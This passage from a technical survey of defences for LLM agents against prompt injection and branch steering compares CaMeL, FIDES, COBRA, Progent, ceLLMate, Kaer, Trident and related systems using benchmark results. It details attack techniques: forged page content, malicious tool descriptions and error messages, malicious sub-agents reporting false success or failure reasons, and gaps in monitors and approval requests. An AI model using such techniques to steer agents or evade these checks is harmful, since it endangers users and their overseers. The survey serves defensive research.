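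In SPA, the label check stopped about 53% of runs, usually because an untrusted tool result was an argument to a tool that required trusted input. The check reduced successful attacks only from 4 to 0 out of 949, while almost halving the number of completed tasks. These attacks planted instructions, which SPA's fixed plan already resists, so false data, such as Choi and colleagues used against CaMeL, would be a better test of the labels.

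*Trident* reports newer AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES. With GPT-4.1, an undefended agent completed 82.5% of tasks, CaMeL 42.3% and FIDES 25.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86.6%, 46.4% and 38.1%. On ReplanInject, a new benchmark in which the content of a message usually decides part of the plan, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from an attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. The benchmark comes from the designers of a competing system and concentrates on tasks poorly suited to fixed plans, so it shows where labels fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

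### Approval requests

When a label check fails, the system can ask the user for approval instead of stopping. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels. Those comparisons tested a protected agent working without the user's help against an unprotected agent that could do anything, but many real agents ask for permission before every consequential action. If the unprotected agent has to ask too, labels save the user work, because the user needs to approve only the actions that fail a check.

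On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help. Adding labels raised the figure to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Averaged over repeated runs, the number of approval requests across all completed tasks fell from 48.2 to 32.4 with labels and to 18.8 with FIDES.

Prudentia, which builds on FIDES, completed 59.1% of tasks without help. It gives the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a route that needs no approval. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make next. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approval requests, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed 73.2% of tasks with unlimited approvals, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

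Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is convenient when the whole email is genuine, but riskier for a page that mixes content from several sources. A user who endorsed Supplier A's page would also endorse the advertisement on it. If the user were instead asked to approve the email in Branch 2, the request would at least show the recipient's address and the payment details.

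Asking the user for approval lets an agent complete many tasks it would otherwise fail, but it moves part of the risk to the user. In *Trident*'s tests on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.5, approvals raised FIDES's completion rate from 38.1% to 84.5%. On ReplanInject, attacks on FIDES almost never succeeded without approvals, but about 6% succeeded when the testers granted every request.

### Conditions from trusted sources

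A planner can avoid many of these requests by basing conditions on sources that outsiders can't alter. In the toner plan, if Supplier A's order system returns a status over an authenticated connection, software can read it directly, and no model has to read a web page to find out whether the order went through. The answers about stock and price would have to come from the same system, since either could otherwise make the later steps untrusted. This stops someone who buys an advertisement on Supplier A's site, but not a dishonest supplier or an attacker who makes the checkout really fail.

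It can be hard to tell which sources are safe. *Trident* counts a value as trusted only if nothing an attacker writes can influence it. For instance, a mail server may reliably record who sent each message, but an attacker who changes the text of an email may change which message a search returns. The sender's address in the search result is then untrusted, even though the server recorded it correctly. Similarly, if the agent pays an amount taken from an untrusted invoice, the resulting account balance is untrusted.

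The user is another trusted source, especially for preferences. Before the agent opens any page, the user can say whether it may send payment details by email. COBRA also asks the user clarification questions. Questions of fact are harder because the user may rely on the same compromised source as the agent. If the agent asks whether Supplier A is out of toner, the user may look at the same page and believe the same forged notice. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests should show where each piece of information came from, because an attacker may be able to influence what the user sees.

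Even then, the user has to notice the few requests that matter. In the Trident paper's own attack tests on ReplanInject, only 5.7% to 8.8% of the system's approval requests showed the attacker's action. Most of the rest were for steps in the user's own task.

### When a check is wrong

A label can be wrong when it is first assigned. Costa and colleagues treated a field in AgentDojo as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the amounts of bank transactions counted as trusted. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description, but the planner flagged the transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The label check passed because the planner hadn't read any untrusted text. On a real account, anyone who can send the user money can choose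 the amount, so they could trigger the same branch.

Correct labels don't guarantee a sound decision either. Once a policy endorses an answer, the label no longer restricts its use, even if the answer is false.

If a false answer passes the check, the interpreter runs the selected branch as the planner wrote it, so the harm depends on what that branch is allowed to do.

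## Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA to defend against branch steering. It gives each branch its own permitted destinations, operations and values before the agent reads any untrusted data. An attacker may still choose which branch runs, but if the permissions are right, that branch can't email a stranger or pay more than the user allowed.

### From a plan to a set of permissions

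COBRA checks web requests and tool calls rather than clicks. A click doesn't reveal what it will do, but it can affect a website only by making the browser send the site a request. COBRA interprets these requests with an *agent sitemap*, which lists the operations a site offers, such as placing an order, and the web address and data fields each one uses. MCP tools come with similar descriptions. The user approves each description, and COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version to detect later changes.

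The system then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the plan from the user's request and the approved descriptions. If the plan needs a security-critical value, such as a delivery address, that neither the request nor an authorized source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.
2. Ordinary software parses the plan. It lists the actions, the branches, the variable that each branch condition depends on, and any destinations written into the plan.
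3. The planner attaches *branch permissions* to each branch: the sites and tools it may use, the operations it may perform there, and the values it may send. The planner still hasn't seen any web page.
4. The interpreter runs the plan. At a branch condition, the quarantined model has to return a value of a declared type, such as a number or a date, or report that the information isn't visible.
5. A component called the Branch Resolution Hub activates the selected branch's permissions, combines them with the limits of any branches around it, and fills in values that the plan has collected. A missing value, or one of the wrong type, can't widen a permission.
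6. Outgoing web requests and MCP calls pass through two proxies, which block any that don't fit the active permissions.
7. When execution leaves the branch, the hub restores the permissions of the surrounding part of the plan.

For example, if a branch may pay up to $40, the proxy blocks a request with 80 in the price field, regardless of the price the quarantined model output.

### Branch 2 with permissions

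For the toner plan, the planner might write these permissions:

| Part of the plan | Permitted destination | Permitted operation | Limits on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the product page | Supplier A | View pages | None |
| Branch 1 | Supplier B | Place an order | Toner, at most $200 |
| Main path | Supplier A | Check out | Toner, at most $200 |
| Branch 2 | The user's mail service | Send an email | Only to an address the user supplied |
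| Branch 3 | None | None | None |

The original plan takes the contact address from Supplier A's page, where an attacker can forge it. Under COBRA's rules, the planner should recognize that this address is security-critical and has no trusted source, so COBRA should ask the user for it before the plan runs. An advertisement can still make the interpreter enter Branch 2 by imitating a failed order, but COBRA then blocks email to any address except the one the user gave. At worst, the agent sends payment details to the real supplier.

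Dropping a branch's permissions when the agent leaves it matters most for agents that act by clicking. Suppose a forged button on the checkout page takes the agent to the user's open mailbox. Clicking "Send" there would have no effect, because the main path has no permission to use the mail service.

These limits depend on the planner writing sound rules. Because the hub can fill in values collected during the run, the planner could write an unsafe rule such as "the recipient must be the contact address on the page". The check would then approve any address an attacker put on that page.

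Zingrillo and colleagues tested whether COBRA asks for missing values. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request lacked a necessary value, and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. They then had a simulated user answer the questions in 11 tasks. When the user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks when not under attack, and none of the 11 attacks succeeded. When the user instead told the agent to use the record on file, it stopped safely every time but completed none of the tasks. So the agent would probably send a toner buyer's email if the buyer typed in Supplier A's address, but probably not if the buyer answered "use the address in my account".

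### Results on STEER-Bench and other benchmarks

When the team disabled the component that each STEER-Bench suite targets, 87.4% of the 199 attacks succeeded, compared with none against the complete system. The rate ranged from 55% to 100% across suites because another check sometimes blocked the attack. All ten attacks that try to use a permission left over from an earlier branch succeeded once COBRA stopped refreshing permissions. Four of the five attacks that try to break a limit inside nested branches succeeded once COBRA stopped combining limits. These results are the most direct evidence that permissions need to change from branch to branch.

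COBRA kept 97% of its performance on harmless tasks and raised false alarms in only four of 138 cases, but all four came from the suites on leftover permissions and nested branches. If every harmless case in those suites is paired with at least one attack, the suites contain at most 15 harmless cases, and COBRA wrongly blocked about a quarter or more of them. CaMeL-NOVA plans contain about 40 branches on average, so limits that combine badly could cause more trouble there than one would expect from the 97% figure.

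The team checked COBRA's generated permissions by hand in 30 cases and found 28 correct. For each case, they wrote down the right permissions before running COBRA, then tested whether the generated ones allowed the authorized operations and blocked the others. The cases cover field values, destinations, MCP calls and trusted sources. None comes from the two suites that produced the false alarms, so the check doesn't show how accurately the planner handles nested branches.

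The same team designed COBRA and STEER-Bench, and divided the attacks according to COBRA's components. If the team overlooked a kind of attack, it would be missing from both, so results on other researchers' benchmarks are useful. On those benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Most of these (1,210) were MCPTox cases in which a malicious tool description tries to change which tool the agent calls or what arguments it passes. COBRA completed 79% of the users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 100% for an agent without enforcement, mainly because the planner failed to write a suitable plan.

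One test measures the effect of the web proxy alone. In 21 cases from OS-Harm, the team told an ordinary agent to obey any instructions on the screen. All 21 unauthorized web requests went out without the proxy, and none went out with it. The proxy still let the agent perform the corresponding legitimate operations.

### Limits by website and limits by operation

How much a permission protects depends on how narrow it is. If a site has no approved sitemap, COBRA can restrict which websites the agent contacts but can't tell one operation on a site from another. Zingrillo and colleagues measured the difference on WASP, a benchmark with 21 attacks on agents that use Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab:

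| What the attack does | Attacks | Blocked with limits by website | Blocked with limits by operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts another website | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Performs an unauthorized operation on the same site | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Puts harmful text into an authorized request | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the attacker tries to make it add a deploy key, which can give an outsider access to the code. Both requests go to the same site, so only a limit on operations can allow the comment and block the key. Similarly, if the agent were limited only by website at Supplier A, an attacker who steered it could have it change the delivery address as well as check out.

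Few websites publish such a sitemap, so the team built MESA, which crawls a site and drafts one for the site's owner to review. Uncorrected drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 browser tasks on external websites and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks. Omitting an operation is inconvenient because the agent can't perform it, but omitting a data field can be harmful because COBRA can't limit what goes into that field.

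### What COBRA costs in completed tasks

The team compared COBRA with ordinary agents on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-MCP, allowing up to five attempts per task.

| Model that reads the screen | COBRA's planner | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

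In the top two rows, a stronger model helps COBRA but not the ordinary agent. The comparisons that use the same model throughout are fairer, and in those COBRA completed far fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 140 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 184.

Most of this loss probably comes from planning without seeing what the agent will encounter, since the permissions in these runs limited only which websites it could contact. The loss was greatest in spreadsheets, where Sonnet completed 35 of 47 tasks as an ordinary agent and 14 in COBRA. In the image editor GIMP, Sonnet did better in COBRA, completing 16 of 26 tasks compared with 9 as an ordinary agent.

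Limiting permissions by operation instead of by website may only slightly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Of the 18 browser tasks that MESA's drafts fully covered, COBRA completed 11 with limits by website and 10 of those 11 with limits by operation. But this sample is small and includes only tasks for which the sitemap was already known to be complete. The results on the full set of 361 tasks don't show how the stricter limits that stopped the 14 same-site attacks would affect task completion.

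### What branch permissions let through

The proxies can't verify that a branch condition is true. If a forged notice says that Supplier A has no toner, the agent orders from Supplier B for under $200, and the request fits Branch 1's permissions. COBRA tries to address this during planning, when the planner is supposed to ask the user about any authorization that depends on a fact only an untrusted page can establish. The user could answer that an order from Supplier B is acceptable whenever Supplier A's page shows no stock, which authorizes the order even if the notice is forged. The tests with simulated answers covered only missing values, so they don't show whether this works for conditions.

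Permissions also don't limit how often the agent repeats a permitted operation, so a user can end up paying twice. They can't block free text based on its meaning either, as in the two remaining WASP attacks, because a polite comment and an abusive one go to the same address in the same format. In 13 MCPTox cases, the agent's call was correct, but a compromised server did something harmful after receiving it. The proxy can't enforce the $200 limit if a checkout request doesn't include the total.

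Finally, the proxies check only web traffic and MCP calls. A desktop mail program can send messages through SMTP, the standard protocol for outgoing email, and many applications write directly to local files. In 30 of the 51 OS-Harm attacks, the harmful action would have used such a channel. COBRA stopped these attacks because the actions weren't in the plan, but that protection wouldn't help with Branch 2, which already includes an email. The limit on the email's recipient is therefore much more reliable if the agent uses webmail with an approved sitemap, or an MCP tool, than if it uses a desktop mail program.

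### Permissions for agents without a fixed plan

Several other systems limit an agent that chooses its actions as it goes. These systems set permissions for each task or call instead of each branch.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An automated logic solver then determines whether a change would allow any call that the old rules forbade. Someone has to approve any change that would, but changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. For example, if the agent may send Slack messages and then learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent can narrow the rule to messages sent to alice without asking anyone.

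On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion of permissions approved automatically. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%, and careful human approval reduced it to zero. On ASB, another benchmark of injected instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of changes on AgentDojo needed approval. But a change that only removes permissions can still be wrong. If an attacker falsifies the lookup of the user's Slack name, Progent could narrow the rule to the attacker's name. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and Progent doesn't cover agents that work through a screen.

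ceLLMate does cover browsers. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, introduced the agent sitemaps and the web proxy that COBRA later adapted. Website developers write policies in advance, such as "allow a purchase up to a maximum amount". A language model selects the policies for the user's task and fills in the numbers, and the user confirms them in a dialog. They then stay fixed for the whole session.

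ceLLMate has a partial answer to the missing price. A sitemap can specify which element of the checkout page contains the total, and ceLLMate reads the amount from there before it allows the order. An advertisement or customer review elsewhere on the page shouldn't be able to change that element, whereas it could deceive a model that reads the screen. This works only if the website is honest and the sitemap still points to the right element after a redesign.

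To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that act like a fully compromised agent on GitLab. Each script needed an operation that the policy forbade, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. The researchers state that ceLLMate blocks branch steering, but they acknowledge that no permission system can prevent misuse of an operation it allows. Models can also choose the wrong policy. In 32 shopping tasks that involved a limit or similar value, three leading models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time, so the user has to catch the remaining errors when confirming.

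Zingrillo and colleagues argue that permissions fixed for a whole session are too broad for a task with many branches. In the toner task, session-wide permissions would let the agent send email from the start, in case the checkout failed later. An attacker could then try to trigger the email at any point.

### Checking arguments against the user's intent

A narrower approach is to check whether the user asked for the specific value in a call. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) shows why labeling a value with its source isn't enough. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so a check on the source accepts the address. The paper's system, IntentFlow, compares the address with the recipient the user specified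 and blocks the email.

In 50 attacks of this kind, a check on sources stopped none and IntentFlow stopped all 50. A check modelled on CaMeL also stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the request. In a broader set of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against the source check and 12.0% against IntentFlow. The attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow all changed the content of a message, event or file instead of its destination.

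The tests behind these figures gave IntentFlow a correct statement of the user's intent and identified which documents contained attacks and which arguments decide where an action goes. When IntentFlow had to infer those arguments for unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of them.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) combines argument checks with a limit on use. A permission specifies a tool, the source of each sensitive argument and usually the number of times the agent may make the call. For example, the user's request might authorize a single payment of $100 to a named recipient. A value may also come from a source the user designated, such as a particular bill that contains the account number. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model can approve it.

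On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, where attacks develop over several legitimate-looking steps, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related layer that derives a certificate from the user's request. The certificate can remove existing permissions for a session but can't add any.

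The systems would treat the forged contact address in Branch 2 differently:

| System | How long a permission lasts | When it would stop the forged address |
|---|---|---|
| COBRA | While the branch is active | If the planner requires an address from the user |
| Progent | Until a rule changes | If the rules don't allow that recipient |
| ceLLMate | The whole session | If a policy restricts recipients |
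| IntentFlow | One call | If it knows that the recipient is a sensitive argument |
| ToolFence | A set number of uses, for most actions | If the permission doesn't accept addresses from that page |

None of these argument checks makes Branch 1 safe from a forged stock notice, because the request itself names Supplier B.

### Spending caps

A cap limits the loss even if the agent is wrong about everything else, but it has to cover the whole run. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent with a $50 limit on each purchase could still check out two $49 carts, so ceLLMate can count requests and allow only one checkout.

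The payment software can also enforce the cap, no matter which branch or tool started the payment. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes a payment client for agents that combines a spending policy with a guard against replayed payments. These features address attacks that use manipulated tool results to drain a user's wallet.

A cap doesn't determine which message or purchase uses up the allowance. Dongol gives a computer-checked example in which a monitor allows an agent to send one message per run. An instruction in an attacker's email makes the agent send a secret code first, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate message. If the plan has the agent send the legitimate message before reading the attacker's email, that message uses up the allowance and the attack fails. In the toner task, a $200 cap on the whole run would prevent two $180 orders, but a forged stock notice could still direct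 the only permitted order to Supplier B.

ToolFence avoids part of this problem by tying the single use to a particular recipient and amount. It also reserves the use before making the call. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out. This prevents a second payment, but the agent also can't retry immediately after a harmless timeout.

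### Undoing and delaying actions

Some harm is reversible if the system prepares for it. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into a step that saves what an undo would need, the action, and a script that reverses it. Before deleting a database, the tool saves a copy, because the data can't be reconstructed afterwards. The scheme can't reverse external mail or payments, so the system holds such calls back until earlier agents have finished. It may be possible to cancel an order for toner, perhaps for a fee, but not to recover payment details sent to an attacker.

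*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods. The system carries out reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the task fails, but holds emails and transfers until the task is ready to commit. In a test where 30% of tool calls failed, agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restoring a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), while most other recovery methods managed 0% to 7%.

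The advantage of delay was clearer for emails, where Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This shows that the gate works once a separate check has determined which messages are valid. An attacker who deceives that check can still get a message released.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the delay to examine the task as a whole. It holds file changes in a temporary copy and outgoing messages in a queue. Before releasing anything, it traces how each change or message depends on what the agent read earlier. It can then catch an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and posts the summary to a chat channel, even if each step looks acceptable by itself.

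Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The test favours Cordon because the workflows were designed around dangers that emerge only across several steps. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a message can't be undone after release.

Delay suits the email in Branch 2 better than the checkout. Holding the email until the end of the run gives a real order confirmation time to arrive, and the interpreter could then discard the email. The plan can't hold the checkout, because the condition for Branch 2 depends on the checkout's result, and Atomix returns only a notice that a held action is in the queue. A planner can therefore delay an action only if no later branch depends on its result.

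### Asking the user

Many of these systems ask a person when the software can't decide, which seems to help a lot if the person always answers correctly. In a test of IntentFlow on web destinations that were hard to resolve, blocking every unresolved case let only 46.7% of harmless tasks run. Asking a simulated user who never made a mistake raised this to 93.3%, and no attack succeeded.

Real users make mistakes, and what the request shows them makes a difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a rule that the user had set. The four versions of the approval request gave these results:

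| What the request shows | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the organized version is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the organized version, with a plausible range from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably pay less attention.

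Reports of actual damage show the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one, because approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that file contains.

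The timing of a confirmation request matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study with 48 participants, confirming an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end reduced the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study was about efficiency, not attacks, but early confirmation also improves security if it comes before an irreversible step.

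COBRA asks its clarification questions even earlier, before the agent opens any page. An attacker therefore can't trigger extra questions to wear the user down, or influence the wording of any question. For the toner plan, COBRA could ask whether the agent may email payment details if the checkout fails. A user who had never considered that possibility would probably say no, and the planner could leave out Branch 2.

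## Fewer branches and restricted replanning

A toner plan without Branch 2 stops if the checkout fails. Instead of anticipating that failure, the planner could write a short plan and revise it when something goes wrong. This is called *replanning*, and it spares the planner much guesswork. But the revision comes after the agent has read data that an attacker may control, and a plan is fixed in advance so that such data can't change it.

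### The case against foreseeing everything

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose agents often need to replan. In one of its examples, a user asks for last week's sales figures from a billing service. The plan calls a web address that the service has retired, so the call returns an error. A useful agent would consult the new documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that reads the reply. An agent with a fixed plan may just repeat the failing call.

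A planner could add a branch for this case, and Xiang and colleagues accept that branches help with a few anticipated failures. Branches are harder to write for their second example, in which an agent has to fix failing tests. The agent can't know in advance whether the log will show a simple counting error or a timing problem between processes, and each patch changes the next failure. They add that an attacker may influence which branch runs, and conclude that conditional plans fixed in advance are incomplete for both utility and security.

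The debugging example is a good argument that replanning is useful, because nobody could list the possible logs beforehand. The security argument is weaker, because an attacker who can falsify a branch condition can also falsify the observation that prompts a revision.

Common benchmarks understate how much a fixed plan limits an agent. Xiang and colleagues cite a count in which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harsher test, in which an attacker controls some tools' descriptions, results or error messages. For example, a fake error might recommend a malicious backup tool. Systems with fixed plans typically completed fewer than 12% of tasks under these attacks. The VIGIL system lets the agent consider several routes, and a model checks them against the user's request before any action takes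 effect. It completed more than twice that share of tasks, though about 8% to 12% of the attacks still succeeded.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about permissions, starting from ControlValve, an earlier defence for teams of agents directed by a central model. Before a task begins, ControlValve works out which agents may run in which order and writes rules for the instructions each may receive. If a step breaks these limits, the system can only choose another agent that the limits already allow.

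ControlValve would be more flexible if its policy anticipated every agent that the task might need or that might fail. Mallick and colleagues argue that such a policy would be too permissive to constrain anything. The system could instead rewrite the policy after each surprise, but the new policy would depend on outputs that an attacker may have written.

The argument about permissiveness applies best to a single policy for the whole task. COBRA avoids much of the problem by giving each branch its own permissions, but the planner still has to identify every branch in advance.

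### What unrestricted replanning exposes

If the planner reads everything the agent has found, hostile text can shape any later action, including unplanned ones. Mallick and colleagues tested this on Magentic-One, an undefended system whose central model reads every agent's reply before choosing the next step. With one malicious agent on the team, the attacker succeeded in 65% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Magentic-One also completed more ordinary tasks than any of the defended systems, so letting the planner read everything makes the agent more capable as well as more vulnerable.

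Xiang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest limiting the input to the model that judges a revision. In the billing example, that model would receive the proposed change from the old address to the new one, but not the web page that suggested it. They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it. However, the page may also contain the only evidence that the new address is genuine.

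### Kaer: failure reports from a fixed list

Kaer narrows the reports that reach the planner after a failure. It works as follows:

1. The user selects the capabilities that the task may use, such as browsing or running code. A registry lists what each agent can do and which other agents may receive its output.
2. The planner writes a short sequence of steps and assigns each to one agent.
3. A gateway blocks any tool call outside the capabilities granted for the current step.
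4. If a step fails, the agent picks one or more reasons from a fixed list. It might report that a service failed temporarily, that it lacks a capability, or that it couldn't find some information. The planner sees these reasons but none of the agent's own text.
5. The planner proposes a repair made up of seven permitted operations. It can run a step again, change the step's instructions, capabilities or agent, add or remove a step, or change which earlier outputs a step receives.
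6. Ordinary software checks the revised plan against the same policies as the original. The user must authorize any capability outside the original selection, and the number of repairs is limited.

For the toner task, the first plan might contain only the checkout at Supplier A. If the checkout fails, the planner could retry it or add an order at Supplier B. It couldn't add an email unless the user had selected email as a capability or authorized it at that point. But if email is allowed, Kaer wouldn't stop the agent from sending payment details to a forged address, because the gateway doesn't inspect the arguments of permitted calls.

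An agent can itself report 12 of the 13 reasons on the list. It can report several at once, so it can choose among 2^12 − 1 = 4,095 reports, which gives it about 12 bits of influence per failure. That is far less than free text allows, but enough for the agent to favour some repairs over others.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on Cintra, their own benchmark of 14 attacker goals and 14 tasks that require replanning. In the attack runs, the agent that reads files is malicious. This attacker is stronger than an advertiser who deceives an honest quarantined model, because a malicious agent can report anything. For each system and model, the results cover 820 runs with an attack and 70 without.

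| System | Attacks blocked, Sol | Attacks blocked, Terra | Tasks completed, Sol | Tasks completed, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| ControlValve without rules for instructions | 42.2% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | 91.4% | 78.6% |

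Comparing the two versions of Kaer is the most informative, because they differ only in how an agent reports failure. With Sol, the fixed list reduced successful attacks from 199 to 63. Without its rules, ControlValve completed more tasks but blocked fewer attacks, which also gives some support to the argument about permissive policies. With a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer's advantage nearly disappeared. It blocked 79.9% of attacks, compared with 78.7% for ControlValve, and completed fewer tasks (41.4% compared with 54.3%).

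### Attacks and failures that remain in Kaer

Most of the remaining attacks avoid replanning. In some, a malicious agent reports success and puts an instruction in its output, which the next agent obeys. In others, the agent does no work and replies "Done", which Kaer accepts as success. The attacker achieved its goal in 34% of these "Done" attempts with Sol. Other attacks use the fixed list. If the agent falsely reports that it lacks a capability, the planner may reassign the step to the agent the attacker wanted.

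Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each output reported as successful. If the output is bad, the model can respond only with reasons from the list. When the malicious agent always reported success, this check raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% with both Sol and Terra.

An attacker who knows the list of reasons could do better than these figures suggest. Each reason comes with suggested repairs, and the first suggestion for a missing input is to give the step another agent's output. A malicious agent could therefore keep reporting missing inputs to collect data it was never meant to see. The routing policies and the limit on repairs constrain this attack, but Mallick and colleagues only discuss the attack and do not test it.

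Kaer also fails some tasks because it keeps text from the planner. With both Sol and Terra, it solved the same 8 of the 14 tasks and rarely completed the other 6. Most of those 6 depend on something an agent discovers during the run, such as where a file is, which the fixed list cannot express. In another task, the first plan left out one of the places where customer complaints were stored. Every step succeeded, so Kaer never revised the plan.

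### Trident: answers charged in bits

*Trident* describes a system of the same name in which the planner can query a quarantined model about untrusted data throughout the task. A third model writes the security policy without seeing any untrusted data. Ordinary software, called the *reference monitor*, checks the output of all three models.

The planner can see an answer only if it comes from a finite set specified beforehand, such as yes or no, a category, or a number up to some maximum. For an answer with *k* possible values, the monitor deducts log2 *k* bits from an *influence budget*, *β*, whichever value comes back. If hidden data could affect whether a question or tool call succeeds, the monitor also deducts one bit from a *feedback budget*, *σ*. It refuses any step whose deduction would exceed what is left. Free text, such as an email address, stays sealed, and the planner receives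 a reference that it can pass to a tool without any deduction.

An *observable trace* is the record of the planner's proposals, the replies it received, the calls that the agent executed and how the run ended. *Trident*'s main theorem is that the attacker can select among at most

⌊2^(*β* + *σ*)⌋

observable traces. The proof first shows that the sequence of charged replies determines the trace. If the replies have *k*_1, *k*_2 and so on possible values, there are at most *k*_1 × *k*_2 × … sequences, and the logarithm of this product is the total number of bits charged.

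Suppose the planner in the toner task asks whether the toner is in stock, whether it costs at most $200, and whether the order went through. These answers account for three bits of *β*. The statuses of the three questions and the checkout account for another four bits, of *σ*, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^7 = 128 traces. The true number is smaller, since the planner doesn't need to ask about the price if the toner is out of stock.

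The bound grows quickly in realistic tasks. In a sample run, an agent compared two suppliers' offers and paid the only one that could deliver on time. The monitor counted 10.8 bits of influence and 4 of feedback, which allows nearly 29,000 traces. Six of those bits came from the number of records in the reply to the payment. On the ReplanInject benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. Even 19 and 5 bits allow 2^24 traces, or about 17 million, which is also the upper limit for a committed plan with 24 two-way branches that rejoin.

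With both budgets at zero, untrusted data can't change the trace, so the agent acts as if its plan had no branches.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem holds however the models behave, and it has a machine-checked proof. It compares runs with the same request, policies, random choices and user decisions, and it assumes that:

- each model sees only what the design gives it, and every tool call goes through the monitor;
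- tools correctly declare which data they read and change;
- the monitor's records track every way in which stored values depend on untrusted data;
- the administrator's policy stays fixed, the software that checks policies is sound, and the attacker can't tamper with approval requests;
- the agent takes one action at a time, and every tool call that the monitor admits succeeds.

The last assumption excludes the failures that recovery branches exist to handle, such as a checkout that times out after the shop has charged the user. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who persuades the user to approve something, because it holds the user's decisions fixed.

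Even a few traces can include a harmful one. If the planner receives only a yes or no on whether the toner order went through, one false answer is still enough to make the agent email the payment details.

The contact address doesn't add to the count. It stays sealed, so two runs that email different people can have the same trace. By the earlier measure of influence, a free-text address gave the attacker about 103 bits, but Trident counts none of them. Only a policy that requires a trusted recipient can keep the email from going to a stranger, because the budget doesn't limit the choice of address.

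### Limits on the order and number of calls

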